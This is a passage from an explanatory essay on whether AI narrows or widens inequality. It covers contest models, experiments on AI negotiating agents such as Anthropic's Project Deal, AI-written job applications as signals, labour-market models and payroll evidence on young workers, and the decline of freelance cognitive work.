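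Even adding the same amount of effort to both sides doesn't level every contest. In another common formula, the result depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. *New contest success functions* (2014) recounts that Skaperdas derived both forms in 1996 from different assumptions about which changes in effort should leave everyone's chances the same. If the difference formula gives the tenant the same 20 percent chance at the start, adding 10 to each side's effort leaves that chance unchanged, and multiplying both efforts by ten cuts it to about one in a million. The difference formula suits contests with little luck, where a big enough lead nearly guarantees a win.

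AI may not save the two sides any money either. Suppose two equally strong sides compete for $1,000 under the ratio formula. One percent more effort raises a side's chance of winning by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $2.50. Each side keeps adding effort until another 1 percent costs $2.50, which happens when it has spent $250. If AI makes effort ten times cheaper, each side puts in ten times as much, still spends $250 and still wins half the time. Whoever decides the contest then has ten times as much to read. American courts may be starting to face this problem as more people file lawsuits without a lawyer.

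### Project Deal

We can't use a contest formula to work out how much better a stronger AI model does for its user. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people and their own belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office, and its model Claude interviewed each for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the office messaging service, without consulting their users.

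Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't learn about this difference, or which market was real, until they had completed a survey. The real market was one of the two with only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants then brought in the belongings and exchanged them.

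| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Chance that an item sold | 7 percentage points higher, though this could be due to chance |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |

The median item sold for $12 and the average price was about $20, so a difference of $2.50 matters. On these estimates, the two price effects nearly cancel out when both sides have Opus, leaving the price only 23 cents higher than if both had Haiku. The stronger model's price advantage therefore came almost entirely from facing a weaker one.

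The price difference was much larger for some items. One seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. Haiku asked $40 for it, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice that they had done worse. Participants rated each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant it was fair to both sides and either end meant it was unfair to one side. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Deals that seemed unfair to the buyer could have offset deals that seemed unfair to the seller in these averages, but other answers also showed little difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's,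 a split that could easily be due to chance.

If losing parties can't tell that their agent is weak, they have no reason to complain or switch to a better one. Buyers in an ordinary shop can compare prices with a friend, but that would be harder if their agents negotiated every price privately.

The experiment was small, and its participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded spare belongings with colleagues. Some told their agents to be nice. A company that depends on negotiation for its income would probably push harder, which could widen the gap between models. Only 52 people finished the survey, too few to rule out a modest difference in satisfaction. Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals, so the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. Anthropic also sells both models and benefits if customers believe the more expensive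 one is worth paying for.

### The model or the instructions

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees at six offices swapped books, also found that the model affected negotiations more than the instructions did. Its market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of books agreed with its owner's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

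Imas, Lee and Misra found in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) that the person giving the instructions matters a great deal. They had people write instructions for agents negotiating the sale of a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could find a similar car for $22,000, so they had $4,000 to divide between them. Each participant wrote instructions for both the buyer and the seller, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus based on their agents' results. Everyone had the same goal and the same information about the car.

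The results still differed at least as much as when people negotiated directly. The personal characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions explained about 17 percent of the variation, although the agents had no information about who those people were. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to do what its user wants "machine fluency", and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. A much larger competition, which *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) attributes to Vaccaro and colleagues, provides similar evidence. In it, 286 people wrote instructions for 182,812 negotiations, and their strategies were identified as a central influence on the results.

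These findings conflict with Anthropic's, but the tasks differed. A Project Deal participant who told an agent to "lowball at first" was mostly choosing a style, while participants in the car experiment wrote a strategy for many situations and could improve it after each test. Good instructions probably matter more when people put that much work into them. In that case, equal access to the best model would remove one advantage of wealth, but people who write better instructions would still get better deals.

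Differences between models were large when the weaker ones were very weak. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain over real cars, electronics and homes. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. To measure the disadvantage of having a weak agent, the study compared negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, with negotiations between DeepSeek-R1 and one of three weaker models.

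Buyers with a weak agent paid 1 to 2 percent more than buyers with the strong one, or $200 to $400 more on a $20,000 car. Sellers with a weak agent received 7 to 14 percent less. The sellers' figures are changes in the sale price, so the percentage loss of profit would be larger, although Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes them as a loss of up to 14 percent in profit. If a dealer bought a car for $17,000, a 7 percent fall from a sale price of $20,000 would cut the profit from $3,000 to $1,600. The estimates are based on only 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed, and the average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive homes probably dominate them.

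A weak agent was also riskier for people with little money. The worst model, a small version of the open-weight Qwen2.5, exceeded its user's budget in nearly 12 percent of cases, compared with under 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the full retail price. With generous budgets, agents bargained less, and some revealed the budget and then paid more than the retail price. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may make such mistakes less often.

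### Cover letters that everyone can write

Job applications usually have many contestants. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (2026) gives the general version of the ratio formula, in which a contestant's chance is their effort divided by the total effort of all contestants. If 50 equally good people apply for a job, each has a 2 percent chance. An applicant who doubles their effort with AI raises this to 3.9 percent, but if all 50 do, it falls back to 2 percent.

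Making it easier to apply can also attract more applicants. In 2025 LinkedIn reported that applications had risen 45 percent in a year. If each job drew 45 percent more applicants, the 2 percent chance would fall to about 1.4 percent. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) notes a similar surge in proposals for research funding, which people have linked to AI.

A good cover letter used to help employers choose because it took effort to write. A skilled programmer who understands a job can explain fairly quickly how they would do it, while a weaker one would need longer and might not bother. Economists call such a letter a signal, because it reveals something the employer can't observe directly. If AI can write a well-tailored letter for anyone in seconds, the letter no longer helps the employer tell the two applicants apart.

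Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs and send a written proposal with each bid. They used an AI model to score how closely each proposal for a coding job matched the advertisement. Before AI writing tools became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting their bid by $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers cared much less about tailoring, which no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully.

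To estimate who would gain and lose, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market using the earlier data and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information.

| | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | 19% less often |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | 14% more often |
| Average wages | 5% lower |
| Jobs that end in a hire | 1.5% fewer |
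| Workers' total benefit | 4% lower |
| Employers' total benefit | less than 1% higher |

Employers lose information but also pay less, so they end up about as well off as before. Able workers are worse off because they tend to charge more and can no longer show that they are worth it. In this case, AI narrows the gap in hiring by making it harder to find the best person for the job.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website after it launched a tool in April 2023 that wrote proposals with one click. Only members who paid at least $8.95 a month could use it. They could also send up to 100 bids a month, compared with six for free members, so paying gave them both better proposals and more bids.

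The tool made letters more alike, because workers who had written less tailored ones improved most. Over the following months, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks (private conversations started by the employer) fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who still wrote their own lost some of the benefit of tailoring them. Access to the tool seems to have raised a worker's chance of a callback by about 5 percent, though the evidence is weak. It didn't detectably change the total number of people hired, so if the tool did help its users, they probably gained at other applicants' expense.

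Cui and colleagues also did not find the fall in wages that the simulation predicts. The simulation removes all the information from letters, while in the real market only about 17 percent of letters came from the tool. Employers could also look for information elsewhere, and they began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, which reflect past jobs on the site. The correlation between these scores and callbacks rose by 22 percent.

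This favours workers who already have a good record over newcomers. Talented newcomers may lose the most, since a good letter was one of their few ways to compete with someone who had hundreds of reviews. Reputation may also be a poor substitute for the letter, as Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers can see explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Skilled people who write badly probably gain, because for the many online workers who struggle with English, the letter may have measured their English more than their skill.

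Most users sent the AI's draft letter with little or no change, but a given worker was more likely to get the job when they spent longer editing. This could mean that editing improves the letter, or that workers spend more time on applications for jobs that suit them.

### What employers and universities can test instead

In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) use a mathematical model to work out when a test can still reveal ability. Contestants divide their effort between routine work, which AI makes much more productive, and creative work, which pays off more for able people. Employers see only the overall result. As AI improves, contestants shift towards routine work, and once AI is good enough, they all do the same thing and employers can learn nothing about ability from the result. Before that point, competition leads contestants, especially weaker ones, to do extra routine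 work to raise their scores.

Qiu and colleagues compared the model with nearly 1,500 programs from contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best prediction software. Stronger contestants used roughly 50 percent more creative techniques than weaker ones but about the same number of routine ones. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of effort, but the contests took place before ChatGPT was released, so they can't show how AI affects that distinction.

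The economists recommend tests that depend mainly on creative work, and bigger rewards for the top performers. Google is trying out interviews in which candidates fix broken code with an AI assistant and the interviewer judges how well they direct and check it. Testing creative work helps only while AI adds less to it than to routine work, which may not last as models improve. Bigger rewards would also widen the income gap, even if they made the contest a better test of ability.

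University admissions face the same problem. Galdin and Silbert cite research that found essays are important for identifying good applicants. Rich families could already pay for help with essays, so AI gives other applicants help they lacked. But the number of places stays the same, and universities that stop trusting essays may rely more on exams, interviews or school reputation. If tutors and private schools help with those more than AI does, the change could favour the families who used to pay for essay help.

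### Consumers against companies with experts

The case for AI as an equaliser is stronger when a consumer deals with a company, because the company already has lawyers, pricing specialists and trained negotiators, while most of its customers have no help. Suppose each side's chance of winning a dispute equals its share of the total effort, and the customer can put in 1 unit and the company 40. The customer then has a 2 percent chance of winning. If AI adds 10 units to each side, that chance rises to 18 percent. If AI helps only the customer, it rises to 22 percent. But if AI adds 10 units to the customer's side and multiplies the company's effort by ten, the customer's chance is still less than 3 percent.

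Any help can matter a great deal when the alternative is to give up, as many debtors do when a company sues them. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* similarly argues that agents could make it worthwhile to compare insurance policies, look for a contractor or negotiate a lease, tasks that many people now skip because they take too long. Sharp and colleagues add that consumers' agents could point out deceptive prices.

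Comparison shopping also differs from most contests because customers don't have to beat each other. If everyone's agent looks for the cheapest car insurance, insurers have to compete harder and prices may fall for all customers. Agents bidding for the same apartment, by contrast, push up the rent.

The bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives this argument some support. A weak agent cost the buyer only 1 or 2 percent compared with a strong one, so a free agent might get a consumer most of the available discount. But the experiment had no human buyers, so it can't show that a weak agent does better than a person bargaining alone. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that he wouldn't trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase. Small businesses that sell to large ones have more to lose, because a weak agent cost sellers much more than it cost buyers. Some of the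 largest American companies are already automating negotiations with suppliers.

Companies can also spread the cost of a good agent over many deals. An agent that gets a 1 percent better price on a $20,000 car is worth $200 to someone who buys one car every few years, but $200,000 a year to a dealer who sells 1,000 cars a year. The dealer can afford the best model and weeks of testing to find the best instructions. A consumer association could do the same by building one good agent for thousands of members to share.

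## Whether narrower skill gaps bring narrower pay gaps

AI can make a weak worker nearly as good as a strong one without making their incomes more equal. Pay also depends on how many people can do the work, and on whether the employer still needs a person to do it. The skill experiments gave everyone the same task, but as Lichtinger points out, tasks differ by occupation and seniority.

A first-year associate at a law firm drafts memos, while a partner looks after clients and decides on legal strategy. If both wrote a memo with AI, the associate might do almost as well as the partner. But the partner's pay doesn't depend on writing memos, so this wouldn't bring their incomes closer. AI could even widen the gap, since it is better at the associate's job than at the partner's. Similarly, if AI makes well-paid analysts much more productive and does nothing for cleaners, analysts may become more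 alike while the gap between analysts and cleaners grows.

Experiments that give workers an AI tool also can't detect automation. The law firm might let AI draft the memos and hire fewer associates, but a study of its employees would leave out the people it didn't hire. To find out what happens to pay, economists have built models of the whole labour market and searched payroll records for early signs of change.

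### Workers and the experts who help them

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, start from an economy without AI in which people differ only in knowledge. A person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems they can solve alone. "Workers" each take on one job, which involves one problem, and produce one unit of output if the problem gets solved. They pass the problems they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". Each request takes up a share h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. The number of workers one solver can help is therefore:

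n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

If workers solve 60 percent of problems alone and each request takes half a unit of time, a solver can help five of them. Those five workers pass on two problems between them on average, which fills the solver's time.

Suppose the solver can handle 90 percent of all problems. The team then produces 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 units, whereas the same six people would produce 3.9 working alone. The solver keeps what remains after paying the workers. If each worker earns 0.65, the solver earns 1.25, which is more than the 0.9 they would produce alone. Because there are five workers for every solver, anything that lowers each worker's pay by 0.05 raises the expert solver's pay by 0.25.

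### AI that advises and AI that works alone

Ide and Talamàs then add AI to this economy. They compare an AI that can only advise workers, like a chatbot that answers questions, with an autonomous one that can also do jobs by itself. They assume that both have the same knowledge and that there is more computing power than people need for help with their own work.

Suppose the AI can solve 85 percent of problems. If it can only advise, some of the computing power stays idle, so its price falls to zero. A person who can't solve any problems alone can take them all to the AI, produce 0.85 on average and keep all of it.

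An autonomous AI is no longer free. Each copy could produce 0.85 by working alone, so a firm that wants to use one as an adviser has to pay that much for it. The AI can help two workers who know nothing, and together they produce 1.70. Once the firm has paid 0.85 for the AI, 0.425 remains for each worker.

The most knowledgeable people are better off with autonomous AI than with AI that can only advise. A person who can solve every problem can help about 13 AI workers. Each worker produces output worth 1 with the expert's help and costs 0.85, so the expert keeps 0.15 from each, or about 2 in total. An AI that can only advise provides none of these workers, and it competes with human experts to help people.

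The table gives the model's solution for a population whose knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, where each request takes half a unit of time.

| | Pay of the least knowledgeable | Pay of the most knowledgeable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | 4.4 |
| AI that only advises (knowledge 0.85) | 0.85 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| Autonomous AI, advanced (0.85) | 0.43 | 2.00 | 4.7 |
| Autonomous AI, basic (0.425) | 0.27 | 2.00 | 7.5 |

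Ide and Talamàs call an autonomous AI "basic" if it knows about as much as the people who were workers before AI arrived, and "advanced" if it knows about as much as the solvers. In this example, the boundary between the two is about 0.76.

Basic AI hurts the least knowledgeable because the best solvers stop helping people and supervise AI workers instead. Some workers move up to fill the empty solver jobs. Before AI, the solver who helped the least knowledgeable worker could handle 76 percent of problems, but the replacement can handle only 53 percent. With advanced AI, the least knowledgeable get better help than before, and some weaker solvers have to go back to ordinary jobs.

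People who know about as much as the autonomous AI always lose income, because firms can rent a perfect substitute for them. In the advanced case, the pay of someone with knowledge of 0.85 falls from about 1.00 to 0.85. Advanced AI changes the ratio of top to bottom pay only a little, but it moves income from people in the upper middle to those at both ends.

Total output is always higher with autonomous AI, since it uses the computing power that would otherwise sit idle. A government that allowed AI only to advise would get more equal pay but a smaller economy. Part of the extra output from autonomous AI goes to the owners of the computing power rather than to workers.

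This may explain why studies of AI seem to disagree. In the experiments that helped weaker workers most, AI acted as an adviser. For evidence from outside the experiments, Ide and Talamàs cite Berger and colleagues, who found that American employers posted fewer adverts for entry-level office jobs and more for executives after ChatGPT's release. The model predicts this shift if firms treat AI as a basic worker. The agents of late 2026 are also closer to autonomous AI than the chatbots in the experiments were.

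Whether an AI counts as basic or advanced depends on the country, because it takes more knowledge to become a solver where people know more on average. An autonomous AI could therefore lower the pay of the least knowledgeable people in a rich country while raising it in a poor one. This would narrow the pay gap between the two countries but widen it within the rich one.

These results depend on there always being more work than people and machines can do. If there were enough computing power to do every available job, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI would be unemployed. The experts would also lose, rather than gain, if the AI could solve every problem.

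### Easier jobs and more competition for them

Ide and Talamàs leave out the hopeful possibility that AI makes a job easy enough for people who previously couldn't qualify for it. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) call this simplification in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. It raises the output of less skilled people most and lets them compete for better-paid jobs, which holds down pay in those jobs.

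They used data on a generation of American workers to estimate how five kinds of skill (manual, maths, social, technical and verbal) affect pay and choice of occupation. They also had AI models rate how far AI could speed up, take over or simplify each task. They measured inequality by the 90–10 ratio, which divides the pay of someone near the top by the pay of someone near the bottom. With moderate progress in AI, the ratio falls by 24 percent in the long run, so if someone near the top earned five times as much as someone near the bottom, they would end up earning 3.8 times as much. The ratio falls by 13 percent with slow progress and by 33 percent with rapid progress.

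Simplification accounts for all of this narrowing, and without it inequality would rise slightly. Althoff and Reichardt included simplification partly because experiments had found that AI helps weaker workers most, so their model isn't independent evidence that it does. The model adds an estimate of how much pay would change as a result.

The main estimate also assumes that everyone adopts AI, although less skilled workers have been slower to do so. When Althoff and Reichardt add a cost of adoption based on current use, pay still becomes more equal, with the 90–10 ratio falling by 15 percent. But average pay rises by only 0.3 percent, compared with 28 percent without that cost.

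*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) uses a similar approach but reaches the opposite conclusion. In its main model, each occupation requires a minimum level of expertise. AI lowers many of these minimums, so more people qualify, but it also raises productivity, most of all in occupations that already pay well. Hosseini and Lichtinger calculate each effect separately and then together. The 90–10 ratios below come from their figures for pay differences between occupations.

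| | Variance of log pay | 90–10 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.201 | 3.2 |
| Easier entry only | 0.187 | 2.9 |
| Higher productivity only | 0.253 | 3.9 |
| Both | 0.230 | 3.5 |

The variance of log pay measures how far apart wages are in proportional terms. Easier entry narrows these gaps, but higher productivity widens them by more.

How much easier an occupation becomes to enter depends on which of its tasks AI takes over. AI could do a similar share of the tasks of university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. For teaching assistants, these include difficult tasks such as grading, so the share of the workforce qualified for the job grows by nearly 30 percentage points. For aerospace engineers, they are mostly easier tasks such as keeping records, and the remaining work is just as demanding. Few people are close to having the expertise the job requires, so lowering the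 requirement a little qualifies hardly anyone else. The best-paid occupations therefore keep most of their protection from competition.

The two models disagree partly because they use different values for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch from one occupation's services to another's when prices change. Hosseini and Lichtinger set it at 5, while Althoff and Reichardt use 1.57. The example below applies the standard formula to a single occupation.

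| Change in the occupation | Effect on its relative pay if the elasticity is 5 | If it is 1.57 |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker produces 10 percent more | Up 8 percent | Up 3.5 percent |
| 10 percent more people enter | Down 2 percent | Down 6 percent |

With the higher number, workers keep most of the gain from higher productivity and lose little to new competitors. With the lower number, extra output mostly makes the occupation's services cheaper, and newcomers push pay down a lot. Pay gaps are therefore more likely to widen if the higher number is right and to narrow if the lower one is.

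Althoff and Reichardt's number seems better supported because it is the midpoint of two published estimates, 1.34 and 1.81, so Hosseini and Lichtinger may be too pessimistic about inequality. The difference in numbers can't explain the whole disagreement, however, because Althoff and Reichardt also count the narrowing of pay within each occupation, which Hosseini and Lichtinger's model omits. That model also leaves out any new kinds of work that AI might create. Both teams used AI models to judge how much easier AI will make each task, and Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that such judgements are hard to check.

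### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

So far the clearest change in the United States has been in who gets hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three fifths grew by about 10 percent.

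If jobs exposed to AI had kept pace with other jobs, they would have employed 110 young people in 2026 for every 100 in 2022. They employed 89, a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employers mostly hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs rather than dismissing them.

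How people use AI in an occupation seems to affect employment there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but held steady or grew in the second, where employment of workers over 40 also rose slightly. This resembles the contrast between autonomous and advice-only AI in Ide and Talamàs's model.

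Base pay hardly changed, even for new recruits, so comparing the wages of people who have jobs misses most of what happened. Suppose employers who used to hire 100 young people at $50,000 each now hire only 81. Average pay is still $50,000, but total pay falls from $5 million to $4.05 million. The other 19 may find work elsewhere, possibly for less. ADP's base pay figures also exclude bonuses and shares, which are an important part of income in many jobs exposed to AI.

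AI may not have caused the whole decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, and tested whether differences other than exposure could explain the gap in young people's employment.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
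| Working from home | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

The last figure is small enough that it could be due to chance. Adjusting for education halves the gap, but economists disagree about what that means. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect.

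The timing raises another doubt, because exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT, after doing unusually well early in the pandemic. But by late 2022 they were back roughly where they had been before the pandemic, and they kept losing ground for more than three years, which a simple return to normal would not explain.

The decline is also much larger in ADP's records than in a national Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points at ADP's clients but only 2 points in the survey. For professional, information and financial services the two sources agree closely, at 23 and 21 points. Young people have probably lost ground in white-collar industries, but the 19 percent figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

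### Pay records from Denmark

American payroll data don't show which workers use AI. In Denmark, the government can send surveys to every Dane's digital mailbox, and researchers can link the answers to official pay records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, programmers, journalists and teachers, and followed their pay until December 2024.

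Humlum and Vestergaard found that after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users' pay and hours changed no differently from those of other workers. They can rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent in either direction, and they found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Chatbot users earned 4 to 9 percent more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor had an employer who encouraged their use, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT's release.

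If AI makes people more productive, it is surprising that none of the benefit reached their pay. Rigid wages can't fully explain this, since AI also had no effect on the pay of programmers and marketing staff, who negotiate individually. Some people may overestimate how much time they save. Most users (85 percent) said they spent the saved time on other tasks, so their employers may have got more work for the same salary. Others may enjoy the easier work enough not to ask for more money.

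Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't, which counts against the idea that AI directly replaced young staff. By contrast, Hosseini and Lichtinger report that in the United States, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed.

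The two studies identified adopters differently. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers what their employers did, whereas the American study looked for AI skills in job adverts. The Danish measure is better here, because job adverts may miss firms whose staff simply use a chatbot. But the Danish comparison would miss firms that had not yet adopted AI but cut hiring because they expected it to do the work later. The records also end in 2024, before companies could buy the agents available in 2026.

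Danish chatbot users changed occupation more often than other workers, which matters for inequality. Those who switched tended to move into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. The link was strongest among daily users, and among IT support staff, whose occupation doesn't require a formal qualification.

This is what Althoff and Reichardt would expect if AI helps people into jobs that used to be too difficult for them. Switching jobs may also lead people to use AI, because someone who has just started an unfamiliar job has more reason to ask a chatbot for help. The people who switched were too few to affect average pay.

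### Other evidence on jobs and pay

French data show a similar pattern to the Danish data. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France paper by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen most in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts are ending too, and employment at firms that use AI intensively is about what one would expect from the trend at other firms.

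*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates from June to August 2026, when many new graduates look for work. This was true compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when the paper included people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed.

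This is compatible with the ADP figures. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager is employed, but not in an exposed occupation. In ADP's records, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent. If many young people are taking other jobs, how much income they lose depends on what those jobs pay, which neither study measures.

Edlich and Slok (2026) do find that AI has held back wages, especially for the lowest-paid. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, they compared 321 occupations for the investment firm Apollo. They estimate that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in occupations with heavy AI use, and 10.7 percent lower in the bottom quarter of the wage distribution. Top earners had no significant loss. This would widen the income gap, but it conflicts with the ADP and Danish records, which follow individual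 workers' pay and show little change. Occupations with heavy AI use may also have had slower wage growth for other reasons.

If entry-level hiring stays low, the effect on pay could grow over time. Junior staff learn by doing work that is slightly too hard for them, and Althoff and Reichardt's model includes this kind of learning. Someone who misses a first job as an analyst loses the salary and the experience that would have qualified them for a better job. If fewer juniors are trained, senior staff would eventually become scarcer and better paid, unless AI can replace them too.

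The equalising effect of easier entry may come more slowly. A second version of Hosseini and Lichtinger's model includes the time it takes to retrain for a new occupation. They estimate that AI cuts average retraining time from 1.15 years to 0.89, and that easier retraining alone would reduce pay inequality between occupations by about 9 percent in the long run. But only about 80 percent of that reduction would come within nine years, whereas the fall in young people's employment took less than four.

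## What happens to the people who sold cheap cognitive work

Freelancers and call-centre staff used to write, translate and answer questions cheaply for foreign buyers. AI now does much of this work for cents. Buyers save money, but the workers lose income unless the lower price leads buyers to order far more work and still give enough of it to people.

### When a lower price helps the seller

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1 percent price cut raises the amount they buy by about 2 percent. Suppose businesses buy 100 logos a week at $100 each, and AI halves the price. If they then buy 150, their spending falls from $10,000 to $7,500. Spending rises only if they buy more than 200.

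What human designers earn also depends on how much of the work they keep:

human income = price × number of jobs × share of jobs that go to people

| Elasticity | Logos bought at $50 | Total spending | Share people must keep to earn as much as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | $7,071 | Impossible, even with all of them |
| 1 | 200 | $10,000 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283 | $14,142 | 71% |
| 2 | 400 | $20,000 | 50% |

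Even in the last row, the designers make 200 logos to earn what they used to earn from 100. Unless AI also halves the time they spend on each logo, they work longer for the same income.

Company accounts suggest that businesses spend more on cognitive labour when it gets cheaper, but that a shrinking share of that spending goes to people. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from thousands of American businesses that manage their spending through Ramp, Stevens's employer. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of their spending that went to freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. These businesses now spend far more on AI than they ever spent on freelancers, though much of that money probably pays for things they would never have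 hired a freelancer to do.

Stevens estimates that for every dollar businesses cut from their spending on freelance platforms, they spent 3 to 30 cents more on AI. The lower figure comes from the businesses that had relied on freelancers most. It probably exaggerates the saving, because some of them were in the middle of a big project in early 2022 and would have hired fewer freelancers later anyway. The estimate also leaves out the wages of employees who now do the work with AI.

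### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found in *Who is AI replacing?* that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, adverts for writing and coding jobs on freelance platforms had fallen by 21 percent relative to jobs that need more manual work. Adverts for writing jobs fell most, by about 30 percent, according to The Decoder. Research by Teutloff and colleagues, summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), found that among writing and translation jobs, the short ones declined most.

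Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, tracked the sellers as well as the adverts. They used data on every job, bid and payment on a large platform from September 2021 to August 2023 to compare types of work that ChatGPT could do with types it could not.

| Work exposed to ChatGPT | Change relative to other work |
|---|---|
| Jobs posted | −22.1% |
| Bids from freelancers | −16.8% |
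| Total payments | −31.5% |
| Bids per job | about +14% |

Payments fell by more than the number of jobs, so demand at this stage was nowhere near elastic enough to protect sellers. Competition for the remaining jobs also grew, because the number of freelancers fell more slowly than the amount of work. Liu and colleagues think AI encouraged freelancers to stay, since a job that takes half the time can be worth bidding for even when the chance of winning it is lower.

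Some freelancers moved into programming, which paid about $345 a job compared with $239 for other work. ChatGPT could write code from ordinary instructions, so people with little training could now bid for these jobs. Freelancers who switched had no significant loss of earnings. Those who stayed in exposed work lost 20.8 percent, or about $1,230 a year for someone with typical earnings. That was a lot of money for most of the platform's freelancers, because about 92 percent of them came from developing economies, where average output per person was about $6,800 a year.

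Freelancers who were already successful were more likely to switch to programming. People with a perfect rating increased the programming share of their bids by about 19 percent, and everyone else by about 5 percent. People who had earned nothing on the platform before ChatGPT moved slightly away from programming. But three quarters of the freelancers had no reviews, so the "high-skilled" group mostly consists of people who had won a job before, and they may not have been unusually able.

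People who switched to programming also faced more competition. Demand for programming fell about as much as demand for other exposed work, while bids per job rose by roughly 20 percent, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. The data end in 2023, when a chatbot could help a novice write code but couldn't build and test a program by itself. The agents of 2026 can often do that, so switching to programming may no longer protect anyone's income.

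Doing good work didn't reliably protect freelancers either. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations did no better than the rest, and may have done worst. This is compatible with the findings on switching. If AI lets an average writer produce text as good as the best writer's, the best writer loses the advantage that justified charging more, but may still find it easier than a beginner to learn another trade.

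### The newest figures from Upwork

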